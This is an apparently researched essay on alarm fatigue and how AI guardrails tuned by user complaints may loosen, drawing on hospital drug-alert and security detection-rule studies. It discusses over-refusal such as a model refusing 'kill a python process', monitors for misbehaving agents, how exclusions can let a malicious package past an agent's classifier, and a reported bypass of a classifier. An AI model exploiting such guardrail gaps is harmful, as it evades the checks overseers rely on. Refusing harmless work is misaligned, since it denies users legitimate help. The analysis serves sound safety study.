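# Alarm fatigue and the loosening of AI guardrails tuned by user feedback

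## Guardrails, thresholds and the two kinds of error

A guardrail on an AI system is any mechanism that blocks, reroutes or flags users' requests or the system's output. Guardrails make two kinds of error. They block legitimate requests, such as a nurse's question about drug doses, and they let through some of the requests they are meant to stop. AI companies constantly adjust their guardrails, partly in response to complaints about needless blocks. Users rarely report that a guardrail let something dangerous through, so these adjustments may gradually loosen the guardrails. Researchers in other fields have long studied a related problem called alarm fatigue, in which people who receive too many warnings, most of them unimportant, respond to fewer and fewer of them.

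One of the three main kinds of AI guardrail is the classifier, a separate AI system, usually a small one, that rates a request or an answer for harm. OpenAI's *Moderation*, the documentation for its free classifier, gives the example of a frame from a war film. The classifier returns a score between 0 and 1 for each of thirteen categories. The frame gets 0.86 for violence, which produces a flag, and 0.38 for graphic violence, which does not. OpenAI tells developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policies, so a children's website might block the picture and a film archive might ignore the flag. A flag doesn't have to lead to a refusal. When a classifier flags a biology question to Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's strongest models, a less capable model answers instead, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

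In a trained refusal, the model itself declines a request because the developer trained it to, without a separate system. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of a programmer who asks "How to kill a python process", meaning how to stop a stuck program. A model may refuse because the sentence contains "kill". Refusing or blocking harmless requests is called over-refusal. Wording can also lead a model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's o3 model the same question about setting off a pyrotechnic charge in two phrasings. The model answered the drier one in full and refused the blunter one. For GPT-5, they changed the training to grade the answer and rely less on the apparent intent of the question. The reward was a helpfulness score multiplied by a safety score,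 so a plainly unsafe answer earned nothing however helpful it was, while a cautious partial answer could still earn something.

An approval prompt asks the user to approve or reject an agent's action, such as running a command to delete a folder. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that Claude Code, the company's programming agent, originally showed these prompts by default before it ran a command or modified a file. In August 2026, Anthropic replaced that default for most individual and team plans with "auto mode", in which a classifier reviews the agent's riskier actions.

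### Scores and thresholds

A guardrail flags any request or action that scores at or above a threshold someone has chosen. It can make two kinds of error. A false alarm (or false positive) is a harmless request or action that the guardrail flags, and a miss (or false negative) is a harmful one that it lets through. Suppose a company tests a classifier on 1,000 harmless requests and 100 harmful ones at four thresholds. The figures are invented, but real classifiers show the same pattern.

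| Threshold | False alarms among 1,000 harmless requests | Misses among 100 harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 120 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 8 |
| 0.7 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 45 |

Raising the threshold makes the guardrail more permissive, so false alarms fall and misses rise. No threshold brings both to zero, because the scores of harmless and harmful requests overlap. For example, a toxicology student and a poisoner can type the same sentence. The amount of overlap depends on the classifier's discrimination, meaning how well it separates harmful from harmless cases wherever the threshold sits. Engineers often plot the share of harmful cases caught against the share of harmless cases flagged. This gives a curve that runs from flagging everything to flagging nothing. Changing the threshold only moves the guardrail to another point on the same curve. Catching more harmful cases without flagging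 more harmless ones requires better discrimination, which raises the curve.

Anthropic published error rates for two settings of auto mode. A fast first filter, instructed to err towards blocking, flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. When a slower second stage re-examined the flagged actions, false alarms fell to 0.4% and misses rose to 17%. The second stage reasons at length before giving a verdict, so more than the threshold changed, but fewer false alarms still came with more misses. The false alarm rate is far more precise than the miss rate. Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary work, but measured misses on only 52 dangerous actions because real ones are scarce.

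Where to set the threshold depends on which error does more harm. Anthropic accepts extra false alarms for its strongest models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block on purpose so that fewer harmful ones get through. The company made this band much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It later tightened the guardrail again, after researchers at Amazon found a way to bypass it. The new classifier blocked their technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding and debugging work.

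The safety margin makes complaints hard to interpret. When a guardrail blocks a harmless request that falls inside the margin, the user is right to say that the request was harmless, but the guardrail is working as its owner designed it. A complaint about a clear mistake by the guardrail looks much the same.

Trained refusals and approval prompts have no numerical threshold, but each has an equivalent that can be changed. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its GPT-6 Astra model reports that the company trained in an adjustable refusal boundary, which it can make more conservative for users it considers high-risk. For approval prompts, the equivalent is the list of actions that trigger a question. Claude Code, for example, can read a file without asking. If its makers or users let it take more kinds of action without asking, they in effect raise the threshold.

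### When harm is rare

Error rates alone do not tell anyone what a typical flag is worth. That also depends on the base rate, the share of requests that are harmful to begin with. Take 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful, and a guardrail that catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest:

- true alarms: 95% of 100 = 95
- misses: 100 − 95 = 5
- false alarms: 0.5% of 999,900 ≈ 5,000
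- share of flags that are right: 95 ÷ (95 + 5,000) ≈ 2%

So about 98 of every 100 flags are wrong, even though the guardrail's error rates sound excellent. Even if it caught all 100 harmful requests, still only about 2% of its flags would be correct. For half its flags to be correct, the guardrail would have to cut its false-alarm rate to roughly one in 10,500 harmless requests.

The argument is old in computer security. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small computer network that writes a million log records a day and suffers two break-ins, each leaving traces in about ten records. He calculated that even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. He acknowledged that his inputs were assumptions, but the conclusion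 holds for any system in which harmless events vastly outnumber harmful ones.

Where harm is common, a detector can be useful even with a much higher false-alarm rate. *StepShield* (2026) tested monitors for misbehaving AI agents on a set in which 8.1% of cases were bad. One monitor caught 95.4% of the bad cases, and 60% of its alerts were correct, although its false-alarm rate of 5.6% was eleven times the rate in the example above. A simpler pattern-matching monitor flagged 78% of harmless cases, and 91% of its alerts were false.

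The false-alarm rate varies with who is asking. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that Anthropic's classifiers flagged 1.5% of harmless chemistry questions from a general exam-style set and 26% from a much harder, expert-level set. The average over all traffic can therefore be low while chemists find the product close to unusable for their work, and a large share of the complaints would probably come from people like them.

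Suppose the owner of the guardrail in the example raises its threshold, so that it wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless requests and catches 80% of harmful ones (these figures are also invented). False alarms drop from about 5,000 to 1,000, and the share of flags that are right rises from 2% to 7%. Users are happier, and reviewers waste less time. Every number that is easy to collect improves, but misses rise from 5 to 20, and these are hard to count because they are mixed in with nearly 999,000 other unflagged requests.

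### Three ways to cut false alarms

Raising the threshold is the simplest remedy. Another is to add an exclusion, a written exception that stops a rule from flagging a named circumstance. Auto mode comes with several, including one that lets the agent install software packages already listed in the project's files, since a programmer working on the project would install them anyway. This exclusion is sensible, but a harmful act can also fit its terms. If an attacker has slipped a malicious package into the list, the exclusion covers that package too. Broader exclusions can cover more harmful acts. Some Claude Code users wrote rules that allow any command beginning with the name of a programming language, which permits almost anything, and Anthropic suspends such rules while auto mode is on. Adding an exclusion also doesn't change the threshold, so anyone who tracks only the threshold will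 miss it.

The remaining remedy is to make guardrails better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports a system that refused 0.05% of harmless queries during a month of real use, an 87% drop from the company's earlier version, and that also held up better against attack. A probe that uses little compute screens every exchange by reading the model's internal activity. It passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier that examines the question and the answer together, so a false alarm from the probe uses some extra compute but doesn't by itself cause a refusal. *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that, at a fixed level of resistance to attack, larger classifiers generally raised fewer false alarms on chemistry questions. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles harmful requests more safely than its predecessor and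 refuses fewer harmless ones.

Raising a threshold or adding an exclusion can never reduce misses, and will usually add some. Better discrimination can reduce misses and false alarms at once, but it is slow to achieve because it takes new training data, testing and often more computing power, whereas someone can change a threshold or write an exclusion in an afternoon.

In practice companies mix the remedies, so outsiders can't easily interpret a fall in false alarms. In August 2026 Anthropic retrained the biology classifier for Fable 5 and cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. Anthropic said that the classifier had become better at telling harmless questions from risky ones, and that the boundary had also moved to allow more. On misses, the company said it had verified that the classifier "would still generally trigger" for harmful content and for research with dangerous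 uses. That is somewhat reassuring, but the 85% figure doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better discrimination and how much from a smaller safety margin.

### From ignored warnings to missing ones

Alarm fatigue is a change in the people who receive warnings. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes two explanations for it: overload, in which people lack the time or attention to sort useful warnings from useless ones, and desensitisation, in which they respond less to a warning the longer they are exposed to it. Most of the evidence comes from hospitals and computer-security teams. Axelsson guessed that people stop responding when only about 2% of alarms are real, the same share as in the worked example. At that point, he wrote, "no-one will bother to care when the alarm goes off", though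 he had not measured this.

Threshold erosion is a change in the system, in which many small adjustments, each meant to reduce false alarms, gradually weaken a guardrail. A tired user who clicks past a warning has at least received it, and the system can record it. After erosion, the warning no longer appears, and there is often no record to check.

Alarm fatigue can erode guardrails because a warning that everyone dismisses looks unnecessary. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which paid testers rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more approval prompts. Outside the experiment, nearly half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had by June 2026 written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt. Convenience could explain those rules as well as fatigue does.

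Classifiers work differently from trained refusals, and the comparison with hospital alerts is imperfect. A doctor can override an alert, but a chatbot user usually cannot override a classifier that has blocked a question, so the user has no warning to grow numb to. The user can rephrase, leave or complain, and the company then decides whether to loosen the guardrail. Companies invite those complaints. Anthropic tells users on a help page that it is refining its classifiers to block fewer legitimate requests, and that "Your feedback helps guide this work." When it set out Fable 5's cybersecurity rules, it also warned that the classifiers might change in response to feedback.

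A guardrail that starts out too strict and is loosened to the level its owner planned has not eroded. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), for example, said before the model's release that its guardrails would at first cause more friction than the company ultimately wanted, and that the company would keep adjusting them to reduce unnecessary interruptions. It is unclear whether tuning by user dissatisfaction makes guardrails more permissive than their owners intend. A drop in complaints can't settle this, because complaints fall both when a guardrail becomes more accurate and when it stops working.

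## What hospitals learned from ignored alerts

Hospital drug alerts are among the best-documented examples of safety warnings that people dismiss in large numbers. When a doctor enters a prescription, software checks it against the patient's record and rules about doses, allergies, kidney function and dangerous drug combinations. If a rule matches, a warning appears, usually in a box that the doctor has to close before going on. The doctor can change the prescription or override the alert, often by picking a reason from a menu. The software logs the response and the patient's chart records what happened next, so researchers can check whether the doctor was right. A company that loosens a chatbot's classifier rarely has a comparable record of what happened afterward.

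### How often clinicians override alerts

In the earlier research that Ancker and colleagues drew on, clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, found nearly the same range, 46% to 96%, across 23 studies. More recently, O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, reviewed 44 studies of drug-interaction alerts and found an average override rate of about 80%, with individual studies ranging from 55% to 96%.

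Some evidence suggests that override rates for drug-allergy alerts have risen. Légat, Van Laere and colleagues (2018) report two series in *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking*. At two large academic medical centres, the rate rose from 83.3% in 2004 to 87.6% in 2013. In a smaller series, it rose from 69% in 2001 (72 of 105 alerts) to 81% in 2006 (341 of 420). Neither series shows why. Clinicians may have become less attentive, or the alerts may have become less useful as allergy lists grew longer.

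In *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026) counted 101,492 drug-allergy alerts at the University of Alabama at Birmingham Hospital in 2023, about eleven for every patient who triggered any. Prescribers overrode 98.9% of them, including 98.5% of those where the recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening.

Software logs can make clinicians look more compliant than they are. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022) examined the charts behind 382 alerts in the emergency department of Samsung Medical Center in Seoul. According to the log, doctors had followed the alert in 182 of these cases. The charts showed that in at least 155 of them, the doctor had dropped the order and then placed the same one again within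 48 hours.

### When overriding is the right decision

Many overrides are clinically appropriate, so these numbers alone don't measure fatigue or danger. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (2026) lists several innocent explanations for an override, including a duplicate message, a known exception and a justified clinical decision.

The Birmingham data show how a hospital can produce tens of thousands of alerts that clinicians are right to dismiss. Only 9.7% of the allergy alerts involved the drug named in the patient's allergy record. The rest involved a related drug, as when a patient with a recorded morphine allergy is prescribed codeine. Many of the recorded "allergies" were reactions such as nausea, which is usually a side effect and not an immune response. In 70% of alerts, the patient had already received the drug that set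 off the warning, and in just over half of all alerts, the patient had received it after the allergy was recorded.

To find out how often overrides are justified, researchers take a sample, write criteria for each type of alert from published guidelines, and have pharmacists or physicians judge each case from the patient's chart. The studies that Poly and colleagues list gave these results:

| Type of alert | Share of overrides that reviewers judged appropriate |
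|---|---|
| Recorded allergy | 83–100% |
| Duplicate drug | 82–98% |
| Dose | 44–89% |
| Reduced kidney function | 12–88% |
| Interaction between two drugs | 0–84% |
| Drug that is risky for older patients | 14–57% |

Clinicians are nearly always right to override allergy and duplicate-drug alerts, but much less reliably right to override other kinds. Estimates of how often overrides are appropriate vary widely, partly because each research team wrote its own criteria. Reviewers within a team usually agreed closely, but two intensive-care studies of interaction alerts put the share of appropriate overrides at 0% and 84%. O'Sullivan and colleagues also found wide variation across studies, with the share of overrides classed as inappropriate ranging from 3% to over 90%.

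The Seoul study is the most useful for separating good overrides from bad ones because reviewers judged the alerts as well as the responses. Its results show that doctors can be right in almost every override and still ignore more than half of the alerts that matter. Only 28 of the 382 alerts (7.3%) were relevant to the patient. Doctors overrode 355 alerts, and reviewers considered 340 of those overrides (96%) justified. But doctors wrongly overrode 15 of the 28 relevant alerts and followed the other 13.

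These percentages don't describe the department's alerts as a whole, because Park and colleagues deliberately sampled from 20 of the alerts that doctors overrode most often, expecting them to be the least relevant, and left out drug interactions. The reviewers also agreed only modestly about which alerts were relevant, and less well about which responses were appropriate, so a different panel might have changed the small counts of 15 and 13. Still, the arithmetic is the same as for rare harms in AI traffic. When few alerts are relevant, the overall override rate is almost no evidence of how clinicians treat the relevant ones.

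Inappropriate overrides seem to harm patients. Poly and colleagues describe an intensive-care study in which Wong and colleagues counted 16.5 potential or definite adverse drug events per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones. Sicker patients may account for some of the gap, since they take more drugs and have more complications, but the gap appeared for every type of alert in the study.

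The allergy figures from that study are worth working through, because allergy alerts look like the safest ones to remove. Reviewers judged 83.4% of the allergy overrides appropriate. Adverse events followed 0.6% of those, and 11.5% of the inappropriate ones. For 100 overridden allergy alerts, that gives:

- after appropriate overrides: 83.4 × 0.6% ≈ 0.5 events
- after inappropriate overrides: 16.6 × 11.5% ≈ 1.9 events

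About four fifths of the adverse events therefore came from the one sixth of overrides that were wrong. A hospital that switched off the whole category because clinicians are "usually right" to override it would also lose the alerts linked to those events. The effect of losing them is less clear, because clinicians had seen those alerts and dismissed them anyway.

### Overload or desensitisation

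If alert fatigue comes from overload, the remedy is to send fewer useless alerts. If it comes from desensitisation, retiring old alerts or changing how they look should help. Ancker and colleagues tested the two explanations against each other, using records from 112 primary care clinicians at a network of health centres in and around New York City from January 2010 to June 2013.

The clinicians received reminders, such as a prompt to offer a flu vaccine, mostly when they opened a patient's record. They received drug alerts when they prescribed. A typical clinician got more than 4,000 reminders and about 1,000 drug alerts a year, and accepted roughly a fifth of the reminders but almost none of the drug alerts.

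To test for overload, the researchers checked whether clinicians were less likely to accept alerts if they had more work, more complicated patients or more uninformative alerts. They couldn't inspect over a million messages by hand, so they used repeats as a stand-in for uninformative alerts. A repeat was the same alert shown to the same clinician about the same patient within a year. About a quarter of reminders and a third of drug alerts were repeats.

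Clinicians who saw more patients accepted about as many alerts as those who saw fewer. But each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% lower chance that a clinician would accept any given one. Clinicians above the median for reminders per visit accepted 16% of them, while those below it accepted 27%. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of a clinician's reminders that were repeats. The pattern for drug alerts was similar but weaker, probably because acceptance was already near zero and had little room to fall.

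Researchers tested for desensitisation by tracking how 46 clinicians responded each month to six newly introduced reminders. If clinicians were becoming desensitised, acceptance should have peaked early and then declined. Only the reminder for flu vaccination in patients over 65 followed that pattern, probably because many patients had already been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season.

This is decent evidence for overload, but the study compared clinicians with one another, so it can't establish that giving a particular doctor more reminders makes that doctor worse at responding to them. The evidence against desensitisation is weaker. Six reminders is a small sample, and these clinicians had been using the same record system for years. Someone who stopped reading pop-ups in 2006 would show no further decline in 2011. The researchers note that heavy exposure may have hidden an effect.

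Other evidence is mixed. In a trial that Ancker and colleagues cite, doctors' responses to alerts about recruiting patients for clinical research fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks, which looks like desensitisation. In a randomised trial of public health messages, each extra message per week lowered recipients' odds of remembering the content by 41%, which supports the overload explanation. But an influential earlier review found no relation across studies between the number of alerts and the share overridden.

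A newer set of alerts suggests that responses can hold steady for years. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) covers warnings that a patient's genes may slow the breakdown of common anti-inflammatory painkillers. Clinicians overrode 40% of these alerts in 2020, 34% in 2022 and 40% in 2024. They also seem to have been reading them, since they overrode 60% when the patient had an earlier prescription for such a painkiller and only 4% otherwise. There were only 2,361 of these alerts in five years, whereas a typical clinician in the New York study got about 1,000 drug alerts in a single year. Rarity could explain the difference, but so could the fact that most doctors don't already know a patient's genetic result.

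A third possible explanation is probability matching. Psychologists have found that people tend to respond to a signal about as often as it is worth responding to. On this account, "fatigue" is a slightly misleading word, because a doctor who ignores 93% of alerts has learned, perhaps without noticing, that about 93% of them are useless, rather than become worn out. The Seoul figures fit this almost exactly, but the match is suggestive at best because of how the researchers chose their sample. Probability matching would also explain why rest or a lighter workload does little, and why the doctors still miss important alerts, since they respond at about the right rate but to the wrong ones.

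Habit probably adds to the problem. In the New York data, clinicians who overrode a drug alert the first time overrode 99.9% of its repeats for the same patient, while those who first accepted it overrode 58%. Some of these repeated overrides are reasonable, since a drug that suits a patient in March often still suits them in June. But physicians in Birmingham told Masud and colleagues that they often anticipate an alert and pick a meaningless reason, such as the default option, to get past it. The recorded reasons are therefore poor evidence for deciding which alerts to keep.

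### What happened when hospitals changed their alerts

The simplest response to overrides is to retire the alerts that clinicians ignore. At a children's hospital whose results Ancker and colleagues cite, pharmacists overrode 93% of alerts before staff retired the irrelevant ones and 86% afterwards. The rate could have fallen this much without pharmacists reading any alert more carefully. To use invented counts, if pharmacists override 930 of 1,000 alerts and the hospital removes 500 that everybody dismisses, they will override 430 of the remaining 500, which is 86%. The change in the rate also doesn't measure harm to patients.

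A randomised trial in nine intensive care units offers better evidence, because it measured what patients received. The software warned only about drug combinations considered high-risk in intensive care. Staff then gave patients 12% fewer of these combinations, according to *Tailored ICU alerts lead to decrease in high-risk DDIs*, a summary from the American Organization for Nursing Leadership. Four of the nine units had no interaction alerts before the trial, so part of the improvement may come from introducing alerts there rather than reducing them elsewhere. The 12% figure also counts risky combinations, not injuries. Still, this is the most encouraging result for the idea that fewer alerts can improve safety. The reason may be that alerts were kept based on how dangerous the combinations were, whether or not clinicians liked the alerts.

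Some hospitals keep all their alerts but rank them by severity, an approach known as tiering. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026) describes a specialist hospital with three tiers, where mandatory alerts stopped 97% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings stopped 54%, and reminders stopped 1%. More than 50,000 alerts were reminders. Downgrading an alert to a reminder was close to switching it off, even though it still appeared on the screen and in the list of active rules. Pharmacists had downgraded some categories to reminders, including drugs prescribed for an inappropriate condition, and those prescriptions went through more often. The figures don't show whether the downgrades harmed anyone, because they only count prescriptions stopped.

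Tiering may improve attention less than these numbers suggest. *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design* (2019) compared several redesigns, including tiering, shortcuts for common corrections and required reasons for overrides. Only tailoring alerts to the roles of pharmacists and prescribers appeared to make prescribers accept more of them. The two findings are compatible if mandatory alerts work mainly because they are hard to get past, rather than because prescribers find them more convincing.

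Hospitals can also suppress an alert in specified circumstances, much as security teams write exclusions for noisy rules. Masud and colleagues suggest that the Birmingham hospital could safely suppress 52% to 70% of its allergy alerts, presuming that patients who have had a drug before can tolerate it. They haven't tested this on patients, and they acknowledge that clinicians overriding alerts automatically might explain the same data. A record that a patient was given a drug also doesn't show that the patient tolerated it. In many of these cases, the patient received the drug because someone dismissed an earlier alert. If that first override was a mistake and nobody recorded the reaction, the exclusion would keep suppressing the alert for that patient.

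Poly and colleagues describe a patient with a recorded reaction to the antibiotic vancomycin. The clinician overrode the alert, reasoning that the patient had tolerated the drug before, and the patient developed a rash. An exclusion for previously tolerated drugs could have hidden that alert.

Clinicians sometimes override an alert because it is broken, and the sensible response is to repair it. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) describes an alert meant to help nurses identify patients with suicidal thoughts and request an assessment. It fired on diagnoses such as depression anywhere in a patient's problem list, rather than on the reason for admission, and nurses could not act from within it. A hospital that removed alerts based on override rate alone might well have deleted this one, so a high rate is better used as a reason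 to investigate an alert than as the basis for deciding what to do with it.

Machine-learning filters go further and use the overrides as training data. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) describes filters that learn how each prescriber tends to respond and suppress alerts accordingly. The evidence so far shows that these filters are feasible at single sites, but not that they are safe. Such a filter can't directly distinguish a wise override from a careless one. A filter trained on the Seoul responses would have had 15 examples of doctors dismissing a relevant alert and 13 of doctors following one.

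Few studies of these changes measured harm, which is labor-intensive to count because someone has to read the patients' charts. Only five of the 44 studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed assessed clinical outcomes. For allergy alerts, Légat and colleagues found a single study that did, and it reported that overridden alerts seldom led to adverse events.

Baysari, Li and colleagues, in *The impact of drug-drug interaction alerts on drug-drug interactions and patient harms*, followed five Australian hospitals as they introduced electronic records. Two switched on drug interaction alerts and three left them off. Pharmacists reviewed more than 2,000 patient charts from the six months before and after the change. They found 37,229 potential interactions, of which 200, or 0.5%, harmed a patient. The alerts made no significant difference to the rate of harm or of clinically relevant interactions.

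The study recorded only 200 harms across five hospitals and two periods, so it could have missed a modest benefit. Small numbers are a less likely explanation for the result on clinically relevant interactions, because nearly half of all patients had at least one. That result also fits a review of earlier research, *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, which describes the benefit of such software to patients as unproven. If the alerts prevented little harm, removing most of them would add little risk, and the alerts that clinicians overrode would mainly have wasted their time. This is plausible for broad, untailored interaction alerts, but the adverse events in intensive care show that it isn't true of every warning clinicians ignore.

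Hospitals have nonetheless been slow to act on it. Baysari said in Australian Pharmacist's *Are pop-ups doing more harm than good?* that her team had "a lot of trouble" finding hospitals willing to leave interaction alerts off, because everyone assumed that the alerts worked. This differs from threshold erosion, since clinicians have dismissed most drug alerts for two decades and many hospitals still have them. The hospital evidence is therefore strong that people stop responding to warnings, but much weaker that organisations remove warnings as a result. Baysari attributes the hospitals' reluctance to blame. A hospital that adds an alert leaves the clinician to work out which warnings are relevant, and if a patient comes to harm, the clinician can be blamed for dismissing the alert.

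## How security teams silence noisy rules

Hospitals mostly kept the alerts that their clinicians ignored. Computer-security teams also get many alerts, but they often edit the rules that produce them. Some of these rules are public, with a record of every change, so researchers can check whether years of small fixes for false alarms have weakened the rules.

A security operations centre is a team that watches an organisation's computers and networks for attacks. Its software collects logs of events, such as logins and program starts, and compares them with a large set of detection rules. Each rule describes a pattern that could be a sign of an attack. For example, one rule looks for someone using a built-in Windows tool to encode a file, which can be a step in stealing data. When an event matches a rule, an analyst receives an alert and works out whether anything is wrong. A team that wants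 fewer alerts from a rule like this has to change the rule's text, because an event either matches it or doesn't. An AI classifier usually gives a score, so a team can raise the threshold for an alert instead.

### What the analysts receive

The best measurements of alert volume come from one research centre, the National Center for Supercomputing Applications at the University of Illinois, which has a nine-person security team. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) analysed 115.6 million of its network alerts in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*. The team received almost 135,000 alerts a day between April 2018 and August 2020, and almost 25,000 a day between December 2020 and July 2022. By the later period, software was blocking some suspicious traffic automatically, but people still had to handle nearly 14,000 alerts a day.

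The researchers worked out why the alerts from the later period had fired:

| Cause of the alert | Share of alerts |
|---|---|
| Successful attack | 0.01% |
| Failed attack | 27.4% |
| Benign trigger | 48.9% |
| Unknown | 23.7% |

A benign trigger is an alert that correctly matches its rule but was set off by legitimate activity, so it counts as a false alarm here. About 2.7 million of them came from security firms that the centre had hired to test its defences. Even the 0.01% figure overstates how often attacks succeeded, because 1,101 of those 1,114 alerts came from one break-in.

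This centre runs an unusually open network for outside researchers, so other centres may look quite different. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) surveyed 20 practitioners, 45% of whom said they received fewer than 5,000 alerts a day. The 99% in the title is one analyst's estimate from a separate set of interviews, and the researchers concluded that it mostly described benign triggers. One interviewee's customer sold a product called something like a "drop table". Each sale set off an alarm for an attack on the customer's database, because "drop table" is also a command that deletes data. The interviewee thought the rule was poor but said the team couldn't turn it off.

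Security teams ignore alerts, as clinicians do. Alahmadi and colleagues recall the 2013 theft of customers' card data from the American retailer Target. A new detection tool spotted the malware, and analysts in Bangalore alerted a team in Minneapolis, which took no action.

### Ways to quiet a rule

A team with a noisy rule has several options, but most have drawbacks. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran U, 2026) points out that the team rarely has the authority to remove the harmless program that keeps setting off the rule. Writing a more precise rule takes work and may be impossible, because the logs may contain nothing that separates the harmless case from the attack. Lowering the alert's severity doesn't reduce the number of alerts, and deleting the rule ends any attempt to detect the attack. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) suggests throttling, which limits a rule to one alert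 per computer in a given period. It also suggests exclusions for common harmless software, which are easy to write and leave the rest of the rule working.

One rule raises an alert when someone deletes or disables scheduled tasks that belong to Windows security and backup features. Every upgrade of Microsoft's antivirus program set off the rule by removing the program's tasks and putting them back. In December 2022 a maintainer added an exclusion for changes made by a computer's own account rather than a person's, and recorded the reason. The exclusion has no review date, so it stays until someone removes it.

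A maintainer can also lengthen an existing exclusion. Another rule detects programs that read the memory where Windows keeps login credentials, and it has lists of programs to ignore. In November 2021 a maintainer added a fourth program to one of these lists and changed nothing else.

### Counting exclusions over nine years

Both examples come from Sigma, a public collection of detection rules that many organisations copy into their own systems. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran U studied what happens to such exclusions over time. They used rule histories from December 2016 to April 2026, which Long and Evans (2026) had compiled for an earlier study, *Evolution of Log-Based Detection Rules in Public Repositories*. Of 4,204 rules, 2,355 had at least one change to their detection logic, for a total of 8,234 changes.

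Maintainers don't label a revision as narrowing, so the researchers wrote a fixed test that compares each version of a rule with the next. It splits the rule into conditions that describe what to look for and conditions that describe what to ignore. A revision counts as narrowing if it meets two requirements:

- The rule has more exclusion conditions than before, or the same number of conditions with more values listed in them.
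- The rule has no more conditions describing what to look for than before.

The requirement about what the rule looks for prevents a broadened rule from being counted as narrowed. In one revision, a maintainer made a rule watch an additional type of event and added an exclusion so that the new part wouldn't fire needlessly. The exclusions grew, but the rule detected more than before. A withdrawal is the reverse of narrowing, where the exclusions shrink and the rule doesn't gain conditions to look for.

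| What happened to the rule's exclusions | Revisions |
|---|---|
| No change | 5,861 |
| Exclusions added | 1,642 |
| Rewritten with no net change | 354 |
| Exclusions withdrawn | 304 |
| Exclusions added alongside wider detection | 73 |

Maintainers added exclusions 5.4 times as often as they removed them. About 31% of the additions only put new entries in an existing list, so comparing the rules' structure would have missed them.

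Some imbalance is inevitable, because a rule with no exclusions can only gain them, but of the 559 rules whose exclusions maintainers changed, 481 (86%) ended up narrower, while 37 ended up wider and 41 showed no net change. These 559 are only about a quarter of the rules in the study, so most rules didn't follow this pattern. Growth in the collection doesn't explain the trend, since the average number of exclusions gained per rule rose from under 0.1 in the early years to about 0.57 by 2026.

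False alarms seem to have prompted many of these changes. Where the researchers could match a revision to the maintainer's note, words such as "false positive" or "noisy" appeared in 30.9% of notes on narrowing revisions, 15.6% of notes on withdrawals and 3.0% of notes on everything else. Most notes are very short, so false alarms probably prompted more than 30.9% of exclusions.

### How far to trust the count

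Dhananjeyan checked the test by labelling 120 revisions by hand, without looking at the maintainers' notes. In 27 cases, it was unclear from the text alone whether the rule had become narrower. The test had classified 58 of the clear cases as narrowing, and the hand labels matched in 48 of them, or 83%. At that rate, about 1,359 of the 1,642 additions would be genuine. Even if every withdrawal were genuine, the ratio of additions to withdrawals would still be about 4.5 to 1.

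It is harder to know how many narrowing revisions the test missed. The researchers estimate that it found 91% of all narrowing revisions, but this depends heavily on the 5,861 revisions where it detected no change to the exclusions. The hand check produced a clear answer for only 13 of those. None of the 13 was a narrowing, but if one in twenty of the 5,861 were, the test would have missed nearly 300. Only one person rated the 120 revisions in the hand check, discussing 15 of them with an AI assistant, so we don't know how often a second rater would have agreed.

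Dhananjeyan and Kumaran U argue that the test's known blind spots make the ratio too low. In one revision, a maintainer replaced exclusions for two named programs with an exclusion for a whole folder. The test counted this as a withdrawal because the list got shorter, although the rule now ignored more.

At least one kind of error could make the ratio too high. The test counts the individual values in exclusion lists, but not those in the lists of things to look for. Long and Evans describe a rule that flags renamed copies of sensitive Windows programs. When maintainers add a program to this rule, they also exclude that program under its usual name. The test could count this as narrowing even though the rule now covers another program. The hand check should catch these errors in proportion to how common they are, so they probably don't overturn the result, but the ratio isn't a strict minimum.

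### How long exclusions last

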